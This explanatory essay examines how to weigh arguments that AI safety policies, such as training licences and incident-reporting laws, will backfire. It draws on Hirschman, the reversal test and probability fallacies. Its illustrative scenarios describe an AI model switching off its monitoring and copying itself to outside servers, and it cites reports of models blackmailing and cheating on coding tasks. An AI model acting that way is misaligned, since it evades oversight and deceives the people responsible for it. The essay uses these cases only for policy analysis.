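# How to judge arguments that AI safety policies will backfire

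## What a backfire argument claims

A backfire argument claims that a policy will worsen the outcome its supporters want to improve. Opponents of welfare programmes have long claimed that the payments increase poverty by weakening the incentive to work, and opponents of seat-belt laws have long claimed that belted drivers take more risks, so more people die. A common backfire argument against artificial intelligence (AI) safety policies is that any rule strict enough to slow careful companies will put careless ones in the lead. Some of these arguments may well be right, but they are easy to confuse with arguments that a policy will change nothing or will harm something else.

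Critics have made all three complaints about one proposal, to require a licence for training the largest AI models. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, has drafted a detailed version for the United States. A developer would need a licence to train any model using more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure how much computing goes into a model. Applicants would submit plans for managing the model's risks, including how they would shut it down if it proved unacceptably dangerous. Large data centres would need their own licence. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, sketches two designs that apply at other points. In one, Microsoft would get a licence for its data centres and OpenAI would then apply to train a model inside them. In the other, a company would need permission only to release a model, but would then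 have to show that it had trained the model safely.

The United States has no such law. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (December 2026) reported that Congress had reached no consensus on which AI rules to pass. The closest proposal to a general licence is Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan, which would require every AI company to have a federal charter and high-risk systems to get federal approval before release. The plan is a framework and not yet a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

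### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

Jeremy Howard made all three complaints in his essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which criticised a white paper that proposed licensing as one way to control the most capable models. He argued that control would not work because a trained model is a file of numbers, which anyone who bribes or blackmails an insider can copy. He added that an organisation with about $100 million can train its own model, and that volunteers could train one without a data centre by pooling their gaming hardware over the internet. He also argued that licensing would make the world more dangerous. If only a few companies may hold the full models, he reasoned, everyone who competes for money or power has a reason to steal them or take over the companies, and he thought the resulting imbalance of power could destroy society. Finally, he feared for the openness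 he traces to the Enlightenment, including the free sharing of software, which he thinks has done much good.

The economist Albert Hirschman named these objections in his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, a history of arguments against reform since the French Revolution. A *perversity* objection is that the reform will worsen the problem it addresses. A *futility* objection is that it will have no noticeable effect on that problem. A *jeopardy* objection is that the reform, however desirable, endangers something else of value, such as liberty or an earlier achievement. Only a perversity objection is a backfire argument in the sense defined above.

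The labels matter because the objections need different evidence and can undercut each other. A licence that nobody can enforce will not concentrate power in the hands of the licence holders. Howard's essay comes close to this contradiction, but it can be read consistently as claiming that the rule stops everybody except thieves and rich organisations. Whether that is true depends on who would obey the rule. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin (2026) explicitly separates the two objections when he calls some approaches to governing AI development "not merely futile but counterproductive". Showing that a policy is futile does not show that it is counterproductive, which is a much more serious charge.

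Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, revisited Hirschman's three categories of objection thirty years later and concluded that evidence sometimes supports such objections but that they are often speculation. He found true perversity rare. That finding does not carry over directly to a licensing regime for a fast-moving industry, because he mostly studied "nudges", small interventions such as reminders and default options that steer people without forcing them, and he is one of the best-known advocates of nudging. His warning about futility applies more readily. Critics often call a policy futile when its effect is merely small relative to the problem. An anti-smoking measure that prevents 1,000 early deaths a year prevents only a small fraction of the roughly 480,000 such deaths in the United States, yet at the $10 million per life that Sunstein assumes, it is worth about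 $10 billion a year.

In a later essay in The American Prospect, Hirschman also set out the reformers' own stock arguments, one to match each objection. Reformers answer the perversity objection by pleading that disaster is so close that they must act whatever the consequences. They answer futility by claiming that history is on their side, and jeopardy by insisting that the new reform will strengthen the old ones and that all good things go together. He thought the appeal to impending disaster was the easiest of the three to give up.

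That advice is hard to apply to AI, because many supporters of strict rules want them in order to prevent a disaster. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a permanent ban on AI that exceeds human intelligence, wants the government to treat AI development as a national emergency, the Associated Press reports. Supporters like him cannot leave the danger out of their case, and whether it is real is a question for evidence. But Hirschman's criticism does rule out arguing that because the danger is great, the consequences of a particular rule need no examination. They need it all the more, since a rule that backfires is worse when the danger is grave.

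### Partial offset and backfire

Suppose, for illustration, that without a licence the chance of a catastrophe in which people lose control of an AI system is 10 per cent over some fixed period. Inspectors who enforce the licence stop some dangerous training runs, which alone would reduce the chance to 6 per cent. This fall of four percentage points is the *direct effect*, the change in the target outcome that the policy's designers intend.

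Some developers respond by moving their training to a country without inspectors, which adds risk. This added risk is a *side effect*, which means any other change the policy causes, harmful or helpful. Inspectors might also publish the faults they find, and unlicensed companies might then fix the same faults, which would be a helpful side effect. A side effect's *mechanism* is the chain of causes that produces it, such as the chain from the licence to the move abroad to the accident.

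The *offset ratio*, R = S/D, compares a policy's side effects with its direct effect. D is the direct effect's benefit to the target outcome, and S is the net harm from side effects, meaning the harm they do to that outcome minus the help they give. The policy improves the outcome by D − S, or D(1 − R).

| Net harm from side effects | Offset ratio | Chance of catastrophe with the licence | Result |
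|---|---|---|---|
| −1 point | −0.25 | 5% | Side effects help |
| 0 points | 0 | 6% | The licence works as its designers intend |
| 1 point | 0.25 | 7% | Partial offset |
| 4 points | 1 | 10% | No net change |
| 5 points | 1.25 | 11% | Backfire |

A *partial offset* is a ratio between 0 and 1, which means the policy helps, but less than its designers intend. *Backfire* is a ratio above 1, which means the outcome is worse than it would have been without the policy. A critic who shows that some developers would move abroad, and that their work there would be more dangerous, has shown harm from one side effect. To establish backfire, the critic must show that net harm exceeds four points. Hirschman likewise observed that even where a policy provokes perverse reactions, some of its benefit often survives.

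The row in which nothing changes is one form of futility, and writers sometimes mistake it for perversity. People who claim that car-safety rules backfire usually cite a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, but as Sunstein points out, Peltzman found futility. More dangerous driving cancelled out the benefit, which puts the ratio near 1. A policy can also be futile because it has no direct effect, as Howard expects of a licence that people evade by copying models. The ratio is then undefined, since there is no benefit to divide by.

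A policy also needs to do less harm to backfire when its direct benefit is small. Suppose the inspectors are poor and the licence by itself lowers the chance of catastrophe by only half a point. One point of net harm, which only partly offset the benefit in the table, now gives a ratio of 2. Evidence that a rule is hard to enforce can therefore strengthen a backfire argument without revealing any new harm, provided that the harm does not shrink along with the benefit. Often it would shrink, because few companies will move abroad to escape a licence that nobody enforces.

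Every figure in the table is based on a comparison with the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the policy. Comparing with the situation on the day the law passes is usually misleading. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent today and would rise to 10 per cent as models improve, a licensing requirement that keeps it at 7 per cent has worked, even though the risk is higher than when the law passed.

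Even without a licensing law, the government may also control AI more than the law's critics assume. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access, and later that month OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress (2026), in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*, argues that these steps effectively created a licensing system without public criteria. The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, and its case rests partly on distrust of this president. But if its description is even roughly right, critics who say that a licensing law would concentrate power have to compare it with a system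 in which the president's officials already make these decisions in private. A law with published standards and a right of appeal to the courts could concentrate power less than that system does.

### Naming the outcome

Whether a policy backfires depends on the outcome in question. Sunstein reports an example from the legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes. When employers automatically enrol workers in a pension plan, more workers take part. But if the default contribution is low, say 3 per cent of pay, many stay at that rate when they would otherwise have chosen a higher one, and Bubb and Pildes argue that total savings have often fallen as a result. If so, the policy has backfired for a reformer who wanted larger savings, though not for one who wanted wider participation.

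A version of this problem recurs throughout the debate about AI policy. A training licence could lower the risk that people lose control of AI but raise the risk that a few companies or officials gain extreme power through it. In one case from the table, the licence cuts the first risk from 10 to 7 per cent. Suppose it also raises the second from 5 to 9 per cent. If the target is loss of control alone, the result is a partial offset, with a ratio of 0.25. If the target is catastrophe of either kind, and we assume for simplicity that the two are equally bad and cannot both happen, the total risk rises from 15 to 16 per cent. Side effects of five points (one from loss of control, four from concentrated power) then outweigh the direct benefit of four, so the ratio is 1.25 and the licence has backfired.

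In Hirschman's terms, the wider target has turned a jeopardy objection into a perversity objection. Sunstein notes that the two tend to merge once people describe the goal broadly enough. Howard's charge also depends on the target, since concentrated power is a separate harm if licensing aims to keep AI under control and a backfire if it aims to keep society safe. Either target is acceptable, but a critic makes a mistake by proving harm to one outcome and claiming backfire on another, as does a defender who picks a narrow target and ignores everything outside it. A harm outside the target still matters when deciding whether to adopt the policy. It has to be weighed separately, and people who agree on every probability may disagree about how much weight to give it.

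### Strategic arguments

A policy can cause some harms even if nobody changes their plans. For example, if a licence review takes six months, an older model with known security flaws may stay in use six months longer. Other harms occur only because people, firms or states respond to the policy in their own interest, and an argument that depends on such responses is *strategic*.

Hirschman's essay in The American Prospect gives a good example. American reformers wanted to collect child support by deducting it automatically from the wages of absent parents, usually fathers. A memo then circulated listing ways future fathers might react, such as pressing for abortions, taking jobs off the books, or moving to another state under a new identity. Hirschman thought it sensible to consider such reactions in advance. He added that imagining them is very weak evidence of how many people will do these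 things, and that this matters all the more because such lists are so easy to write.

The strategic arguments about AI mostly concern companies and governments. Koonin reasons that democracies would comply with an international agreement to restrain AI development because outsiders can see what they do, while authoritarian states could cheat unobserved. The agreement would then restrain the competitors of the states that cause the most concern. His conclusion depends on four predictions: that democracies comply, that authoritarian states cheat on a scale that matters, that inspectors cannot catch them, and that the advantage they gain adds more danger than the restraint removes. Someone could accept the first three and still expect the cheating to offset only part of the agreement's benefit.

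The first response to a policy can also prompt further responses. AI companies that dislike strict American rules might try to leave the country. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* accepts that they may come to want to leave, but argues that the executive branch could easily stop them, partly with export controls it already has, and probably would. Anyone who argues that a licence will drive developers abroad therefore has to predict how the government would respond, as well as what the companies would want.

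## Why a backfire story can be written for almost any policy

Hirschman gave little weight to the memo about fathers dodging child support because lists like it are so easy to write. Backfire arguments about AI are just as easy, and some come from people who take the danger of AI seriously.

### Four stories about regulation

In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, the pseudonymous 1a3orn tells four stories in which rules meant to make AI safer make it more dangerous. In one, Alice works on an AI company's safety team. She suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities nobody has found, but her manager orders her to work only on getting it past a federal agency. The agency objects that the model is worse than the last version at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. Congress passed the rules before a recent breakthrough, and everyone involved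 knows they are out of date. 1a3orn cites institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, as a real case of misdirected rules.

Another story follows a small group who want to run a harmless experiment on the inner workings of AI models. The agency refuses them computing power without explanation, but approves huge runs by defence companies such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, whose requests fit its forms. One member of the group cannot understand why an agency created to prevent extinction would do this. His colleague replies that it was created by a coalition with incompatible aims, and that it has procedures rather than goals.

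In the story about a ban, a hit film about a murderous AI frightens the United States into closing its AI companies. Researchers emigrate to India and Australia, and China keeps developing AI. Within one to four years AI is as advanced as before, but the work is done in countries that care less about safety. In the meantime Americans did safety research on weak systems, and nearly all of it turns out to be useless.

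In the story about licensing, a law forbids anyone to train a large model without a licence, which outlaws the useful open-source models that people could download and modify. Everyone then has to buy AI from a few big companies. The three largest eventually produce more than half of everything manufactured in the United States. Ordinary government collapses, and these companies dictate policy to what remains of the state.

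1a3orn warns that the stories have "excessive detail" and that they illustrate patterns more than they predict events. 1a3orn deliberately made some of them contradict each other. 1a3orn's actual forecast is that if governments regulate AI heavily, more than one of these patterns will appear.

The stories also differ in how much harm they would establish if true. In the ban story, the world ends up "strictly worse", which is backfire in the full sense. Alice's story shows much less, because she has already spent two months on her suspicions and a colleague another month, and neither has found anything dangerous. Whether the agency reduces safety depends on what she would have found with more time, and on whether its checks stop dangerous models elsewhere.

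1a3orn asks readers who think of a fix for one problem to consider whether the fix would fail in a similar way. That is good advice for someone drafting a law, but as a rule of debate it lets a critic answer every amendment with another backfire story, so no draft could satisfy them.

### Opposite worries about the same policy

The forum post *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* lists such worries without the fiction, including that regulation could worsen political polarisation or raise the risk of war between great powers. One sentence in the post includes both the worry that centralising power makes authoritarian rule more likely and the worry that decentralising it makes misuse more likely. Both may be correct, since they concern different harms. But any policy that changes how widely power is shared will either centralise or decentralise it, so one of the two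 worries will always fit.

The author puts the chance that AI safety work has been good on balance at about 60 per cent, with little confidence in the figure. The post leaves out several worries that the author finds implausible. One reader quickly added four more, including that people convinced by the warnings might turn to violence and that AI might distract from worse threats.

Someone can write a story in which a law works and another in which the same law backfires. Suppose a government is considering a law that would make AI companies report every serious incident, such as a model evading its monitoring, to a public agency within three days.

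If the law passes, a company's lawyers notice that the company has to report only what it knows. They advise managers to close the team that searches old records for odd behaviour, because every discovery now brings an investigation. Engineers stop writing down their suspicions. One model has been switching off its monitoring for a few minutes at a time, and it keeps doing so for a year. By the time somebody notices, the model has copied itself to servers the company does not control.

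If the law fails, the same company finds the model switching off its monitoring, traces the fault to a common training method and quietly fixes it. Its lawyers advise against telling anyone, because customers might leave. A competitor that uses the same method never hears of the fault and gives its own model control of a larger network. That model switches off its monitoring too, and copies itself to servers the competitor does not control.

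The two stories have the same ending and depend on the same motive, a company's fear of embarrassment. The law could have both effects at once, making companies search less and share more of what they find. Which effect is larger depends on facts such as how many incidents are discovered through deliberate searches and how often companies share a training method. Someone can write both stories without knowing any of these facts.

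Liv Boeree has tried a debate format that makes people argue both sides. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, and Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, first debated whether the government should regulate advanced AI. Each then had to make the best case for the other's view and attack his own.

### The reversal test

A critic of the reporting law would normally tell only the story in which the law passes. Audiences may accept that story too readily, because people tend to favour whatever they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study that asked California electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who had very reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had.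 Of those other customers, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their service, and 5.8 per cent preferred the more reliable one.

Bostrom and Ord call it *status quo bias* when someone wrongly prefers an option because it keeps things as they are. To detect it, they propose asking people who object that changing some quantity would be bad overall whether changing it in the opposite direction would be good. Objectors who think that would be bad too should explain why the present value is better than those on either side of it. A quantity that can take many values will have only a few such high points, so it would be a coincidence if we were already at one. Bostrom and Ord were writing about technologies that would safely raise human intelligence. Most people who oppose such technologies would also oppose lowering intelligence, so their position implies that people now have about the right amount.

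For the reporting law, the quantity could be the share of incidents that companies must disclose. A critic who thinks a wider duty would backfire should say whether a narrower one would make AI safer. Some critics would say yes, and they pass the test, though passing shows only that they are consistent. Howard, who wants people to share models openly, might well give the same answer about licensing.

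A critic can also defend the present position without claiming that it is ideal. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, where the cost of switching to the metric system may exceed the benefit even though the metric system is better. A second defence is that the possible losses from a change may be much larger than the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord add that uncertainty alone is a poor reason to do nothing, since the results could also be better than anyone expects. A third defence is that a long process of adjustment has already found the best value. They consider this for human biology, which evolution has adjusted. It could also apply to a tax that officials have revised for decades, but rules for advanced AI are too new to have gone through such a process.

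Bostrom and Ord add a *double reversal test* to account for the disruption that switching can cause. In their example, a poison in the water slightly lowers everyone's intelligence, and people take a permanent gene therapy to restore it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than they were before the poison. Adding more poison to prevent this would be absurd, so they argue that the therapy would have been worth taking even without the poison.

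We could test the reporting law in a similar way by imagining that engineers at rival companies warn each other informally about faults. The warnings stop, the government passes the law to replace them, and later the warnings resume. If we would not repeal the law at that point, we have some reason to think it would have been worth passing even if the warnings had never stopped. The parallel with the therapy is imperfect, because by then the government has paid to set up the agency, and keeping a law usually costs less than starting one.

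The philosopher Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test needs modifying, that Bostrom and Ord missed a way people can justify preferring the status quo, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they thought. The test is also hard to apply to AI because the risk changes even when the law does not, so someone who prefers the status quo has to say whether they want to keep the current law or the current level of risk.

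### Why detail persuades

The detail about lawyers makes both stories about the reporting law more convincing but less likely to be true. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called the underlying mistake the *conjunction fallacy*, which is judging that two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all.

In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because an invasion is only one way a suspension could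 come about. Yet the average estimate was 0.47 per cent with the invasion and 0.14 per cent without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI risk, points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that people cannot have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", because each group saw only one version.

Students made the same mistake about natural disasters. They put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2 per cent, and the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1 per cent.

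Strategic arguments are especially prone to this error because they give people motives. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation to 171 students. Half judged how likely it was that he had killed an employee, and the others judged how likely it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. The students rated the version with the motive as more likely, although he could have had other reasons to kill. A motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act well, is fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader. The lawyers' advice to stop looking for incidents probably meets these conditions.

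Tversky and Kahneman think that people start with an easier question, how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. If a company closes the team that looks for faults, it may well miss a dangerous one. Readers then give the whole story that same high probability, even though it also requires the company to close the team. The probability of the whole story is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each calculated assuming the earlier steps have happened.

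But Tversky and Kahneman also give critics of AI policy some support. They argue that people who judge by scenarios underrate outcomes that can happen in many separate and individually unlikely ways. Their example is the failure of a careful plan, and many laws are careful plans. A reader who rightly finds each of 1a3orn's stories too specific could still underestimate the chance that something like them will happen. Without Alice and the tattoos, we are left with the claim that compliance will take some time away from safety research, which is much more likely to be true than the story but also much less alarming.

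### What a story is worth as evidence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a test for styles of argument in his 2025 essay *Galaxy brain resistance*. He asks how hard it would be to abuse a style of argument to defend a conclusion someone had already reached for other reasons. He argues that a style of argument people can use to justify anything gives no support to any conclusion. Backfire stories do badly on this test, since it took only a paragraph to write one for each side of the reporting law.

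We can quantify the problem with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. We start with a *prior*, the probability that a claim is true before seeing the evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior, expressed as odds, by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose that one policy in ten backfires, and that a clever critic can write a persuasive backfire story about 95 per cent of the policies that backfire and 90 per cent of those that do not. Out of 1,000 policies, 100 backfire, and 95 of these have a persuasive story. Of the 900 that do not backfire, 810 also have one. So 95 of the 905 policies with a persuasive story backfire, which means that hearing the story raises the probability of backfire from 10 per cent to about 10.5 per cent.

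Now suppose that a small trial goes badly for 60 per cent of the policies that backfire and 10 per cent of those that do not. A bad result is then six times as likely if the policy will backfire, so it raises the probability of backfire from 10 per cent to 40 per cent.

| Evidence | How often it appears when a policy backfires | How often it appears otherwise | Likelihood ratio | Probability of backfire |
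|---|---|---|---|---|
| A persuasive story of a kind that is easy to write | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| No persuasive story, despite a serious search | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| A persuasive story of a kind that is hard to write about a good policy | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 26% |
| A bad result in a trial | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |

On these figures, failing to find a story is stronger evidence than finding one, because it cuts the probability nearly in half. Extra stories add little. Even ten independent stories would raise the estimate only to about 16 per cent, and the stories are not independent, since a person who can invent one can usually invent the next.

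1a3orn could fairly object that 90 per cent is a guess. A backfire story would be much stronger evidence if people could rarely write a convincing one about a policy that works, as the table's third row shows. Demanding precedents makes such stories harder to write, and 1a3orn offers some. Besides the review boards, 1a3orn cites the National Environmental Policy Act, which 1a3orn says regulators enforce with exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable ones. Such cases are evidence about how agencies behave, and they deserve more weight than the dialogue around them.

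### In defence of stories

People have to think of a harm before they can measure it. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios help stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. A legislator who hears the story about the lawyers could protect companies that find and report their own faults. The agency could also count the incidents that companies find through internal searches, before and after the law takes effect. If the number falls sharply, the critics have evidence for their story.

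People who raise such harms often meet suspicion. In *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*, Yudkowsky (2007) recalls economist Robin Hanson's proposal for shops that could sell banned products. Yudkowsky replied that some poor mother of five would buy "Dr. Snakeoil's Sulfuric Acid Drink" for her arthritis and die. He meant this as a statement of fact, but some people took it as an argument for regulation. Schubert summarises Yudkowsky's view as being that arguments about facts should be one-sided but arguments about policies should not, because a policy has many consequences, and some can be good and others bad.

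1a3orn draws on the same principle to argue that people who propose an AI policy without looking for its downsides are probably producing something closer to propaganda. That is fair, but the principle applies to critics too. If good policies also have real downsides, finding one does not show whether a policy is good on balance.

Supporters can make the opposite mistake of treating the weakness of backfire stories as proof that a policy works. A worthless story leaves the probability of backfire where it was, at 10 per cent in the example. Anyone who dismissed all 905 stories would dismiss 95 about policies that do backfire.

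It is better to reject a backfire story for a reason specific to that story. The "brief list" leaves out the worry that safety efforts slow down only safety-minded companies, partly because Anthropic, which it counts as safety-minded, had taken the lead. That reason may be wrong, but it depends on a fact about the industry that others can check.

### Stories about AI catastrophe

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a very similar charge against people who expect AI to kill everyone. All three have an interest in the answer, because they work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human labour, and they open by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. The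 chapter with the main argument has about 800 words of conversation between two aliens, over 1,400 words about an imaginary company and, according to Barnett and colleagues, almost no experimental evidence.

Barnett and colleagues want a theory that makes testable predictions about the weaker systems that come before a hostile superintelligence. They agree that demanding proof from an actual hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour in today's chatbots reveals little about their goals, because companies train them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that we could say the same about anybody. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but we should not believe that without specific evidence of a plot.

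The comparison works because offices have a long record of homemade cookies and almost no poisonings, so the prior probability of poisoning is very low. Nobody has such a record for AI that is much more capable than people. Friendly behaviour can also be much weaker evidence than rare bad behaviour. Suppose a model with alien goals behaves well in 99 per cent of tests, and a model without them in 99.9 per cent. Good behaviour then hardly distinguishes the two, but bad behaviour is ten times as likely from the model with alien goals.

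Yudkowsky and Soares list bad behaviour by real models, including blackmail and regular cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that people blackmail and cheat too, so the examples fit human-like motives better than alien ones. This disagreement is useful because it is about what each theory predicts, so further experiments could help settle it.

Barnett and colleagues should meet the same standard. They expect AI to become powerful gradually, which would give people time to notice and correct problems. They support this partly with a factual claim, that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But they also ask readers to imagine generations of genetically enhanced humans who could eventually defeat everyone else. They reject the book's comparison with dragons because dragons do not exist, although these enhanced humans do not exist either.

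Most backfire arguments about AI safety need both kinds of story. 1a3orn's exiled researchers would raise the risk of extinction only if advanced AI could kill everyone. Someone who dismisses that danger as unfalsifiable can still object that a ban would waste money or weaken the United States, but cannot also claim that it would raise the risk of extinction. Likewise, a supporter of the ban who learned something from the story of Sable cannot reject the story of Alice for being fiction.

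## Turning a story into an estimate

In the story about the reporting law, an AI company takes its lawyers' advice, closes the team that looks for odd behaviour and misses a dangerous model. To decide whether that is a good reason to reject the law, we need to know roughly how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and how much good the law would do anyway. We can work this out in six steps:

1. Choose the outcome to measure, and say what would happen to it without the policy.
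2. Split the story into links, each of which leads to the next.
3. Estimate the probability of each link, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results.
4. Estimate the harm if every link holds, in the same units as the direct effect.
5. Look for helpful side effects as hard as for harmful ones, and estimate them in the same way.
6. Find how far each number would have to move to reverse the verdict.

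People who model the dangers of AI itself use a similar method. They split scenarios into measurable steps and ask experts for probabilities where data is missing, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the field as "still in its infancy."

For the reporting law, we could count serious accidents involving AI worldwide over the next ten years. The counterfactual is the number of accidents there would be without the law, given that companies would still quietly fix some faults and warn each other about a few.

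### Estimating a chain of events

Suppose a critic and a supporter of the law each estimate the links in the story. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Link, assuming the earlier ones have happened | Critic | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers advise the company to look for fewer faults | 80% | 90% |
| Managers close the team that looks for them | 80% | 50% |
| The team would have found serious faults | 80% | 80% |
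| Nobody else finds those faults in time | 80% | 75% |
| The faults cause accidents | 80% | 75% |
| The whole story | 33% | 20% |

The critic finds every link convincing, but the whole story has only a one in three chance of coming true, because 0.8 to the fifth power is about 0.33. Courts face a version of this problem. Schwartz and Sober describe a negligence case in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* in which the plaintiff must prove a breach of duty, causation and damages. If each has a probability of 0.6, multiplying them gives the whole claim a probability of only 0.216. But a jury that considers them one at a time will find for the plaintiff.

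The rate at which managers ordinarily close safety teams would be far too low an estimate for the second link in the table, because these managers' lawyers have just told them to look for fewer faults.

The table also shows where the two people disagree. If the critic accepted the supporter's 50 per cent estimate for the managers and changed nothing else, the critic's total would fall to 20 per cent too. Instead of arguing about whether the law is dangerous, they can find out how managers respond to this kind of advice.

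### The multiple-stage fallacy

A supporter of the policy who wanted to dismiss the story could keep adding links. For example, the lawyers must read the law closely, agree among themselves and get a meeting with the managers, who must then find other work for the team. Ten links at 80 per cent each give an overall probability of 11 per cent, although the story is the same as before.

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to survive, gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, and multiplied the probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that a low estimate may have been reasonable at the time. But by late March 2016 Trump had survived four stages, and Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of surviving the other two, while prediction markets gave him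 a 75 per cent chance.

A candidate who survives four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and so more likely to survive the next two. People find it hard to allow for this in advance because they have to imagine being surprised. NECSI's *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* adds that every candidate faces difficulties, so one way to check the estimate is to add up all the candidates' chances. If each of the seventeen main candidates had faced six hurdles, with a 50 per cent chance of clearing each one, their chances of winning would have added up to only about 27 per cent, although one of them had to win.

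Yudkowsky gave the name *multiple-stage fallacy* to the mistake of splitting a claim into many steps and judging each too unlikely, which makes almost anything look improbable. People tend to forget that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. They also tend to choose middling probabilities and avoid figures like 97 per cent, even where the evidence supports them. Readers who know about the conjunction fallacy may be easier to fool, because they have learned to distrust long stories.

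Yudkowsky concluded that people should avoid the method. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, disagreed. Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones, and that the method helps people notice what could go wrong with a plan. He added that people often predict what share of a website's visitors will become customers by estimating each step, and that they do much better this way than by guessing the total. That is a success for the method, but a website's owners can measure every step and soon learn the result, which nobody can do for a law that has not passed.

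A safer practice is to also estimate the total directly and check whether the two answers agree. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, multiplies the probabilities of six premises to reach about a 5 per cent chance that power-seeking AI systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. (He later raised his estimate to above 10 per cent.) In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, assessed the same premises and put the chance that all six were true at 1 per cent. But multiplying their median answers to the separate premises gives only about 0.2 per cent, as Carlsmith notes in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Multiplying medians can give a different answer from the median overall estimate even without bias, so bias does not explain the whole fivefold gap, but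 a gap that large is a good reason to recheck the steps.

Merging the steps only partly solves the problem. Carlsmith points out that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things must be true at once.

### Other routes to the same result

Multiplying the probabilities of the links gives the probability of one route to a harm, and there may be other routes. Even if a company keeps its fault-finding team, its engineers might stop writing down their suspicions for fear of an investigation. A critic can fairly count that as a separate side effect with its own chain. Carlsmith treats his 5 per cent estimate as a lower bound for this reason, and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all his premises.

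The blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five stages and estimated a 2.6 per cent chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this omits several routes to disaster, including a gradual loss of power to AI. Bentham's Bulldog had already answered part of this objection by estimating deliberate misuse separately, at 8 per cent. He also argued that people who don't multiply the probabilities make the opposite mistake and overestimate the risk.

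Harms shows that the choice of which outcome to split into steps also matters. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and somebody casually gives each year a 99 per cent chance of survival. The chance of extinction over the century is then 63 per cent. Either disaster or safety can be made to look unlikely by splitting it into many steps that must all happen. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly objects that Carlsmith's report may underestimate the risk because it frames the problem as avoiding a catastrophe rather than reaching a safe state.

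Critics who list many side effects may slightly overestimate the chance of each and so badly overestimate the chance that at least one happens, an error described in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. If a law has twenty independent possible side effects, each with a 2 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 33 per cent. A critic who puts each at 5 per cent will get 64 per cent, or 100 per cent if they simply add the chances up.

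### Adding up the side effects

Suppose the reporting law would directly prevent 10 accidents in ten years, because companies would fix faults that their rivals report. Suppose it also has three possible side effects, all independent. These figures are hypothetical too, and they include the supporter's 20 per cent for the closure of the teams.

| Side effect | Probability | Extra accidents if it happens | Expected extra accidents |
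|---|---|---|---|
| Staff write reports when they could be fixing faults | 0.4 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Companies close their fault-finding teams | 0.2 | 15 | 3.0 |
| Criminals steal the agency's files on unfixed faults | 0.1 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Total | | | 7.4 |

We calculate the *expected* harm, which is the average over all the possibilities, by multiplying each harm by its probability and adding the results. The side effects cause 7.4 extra accidents on average and the direct effect prevents 10, so the expected net effect is 2.6 fewer accidents.

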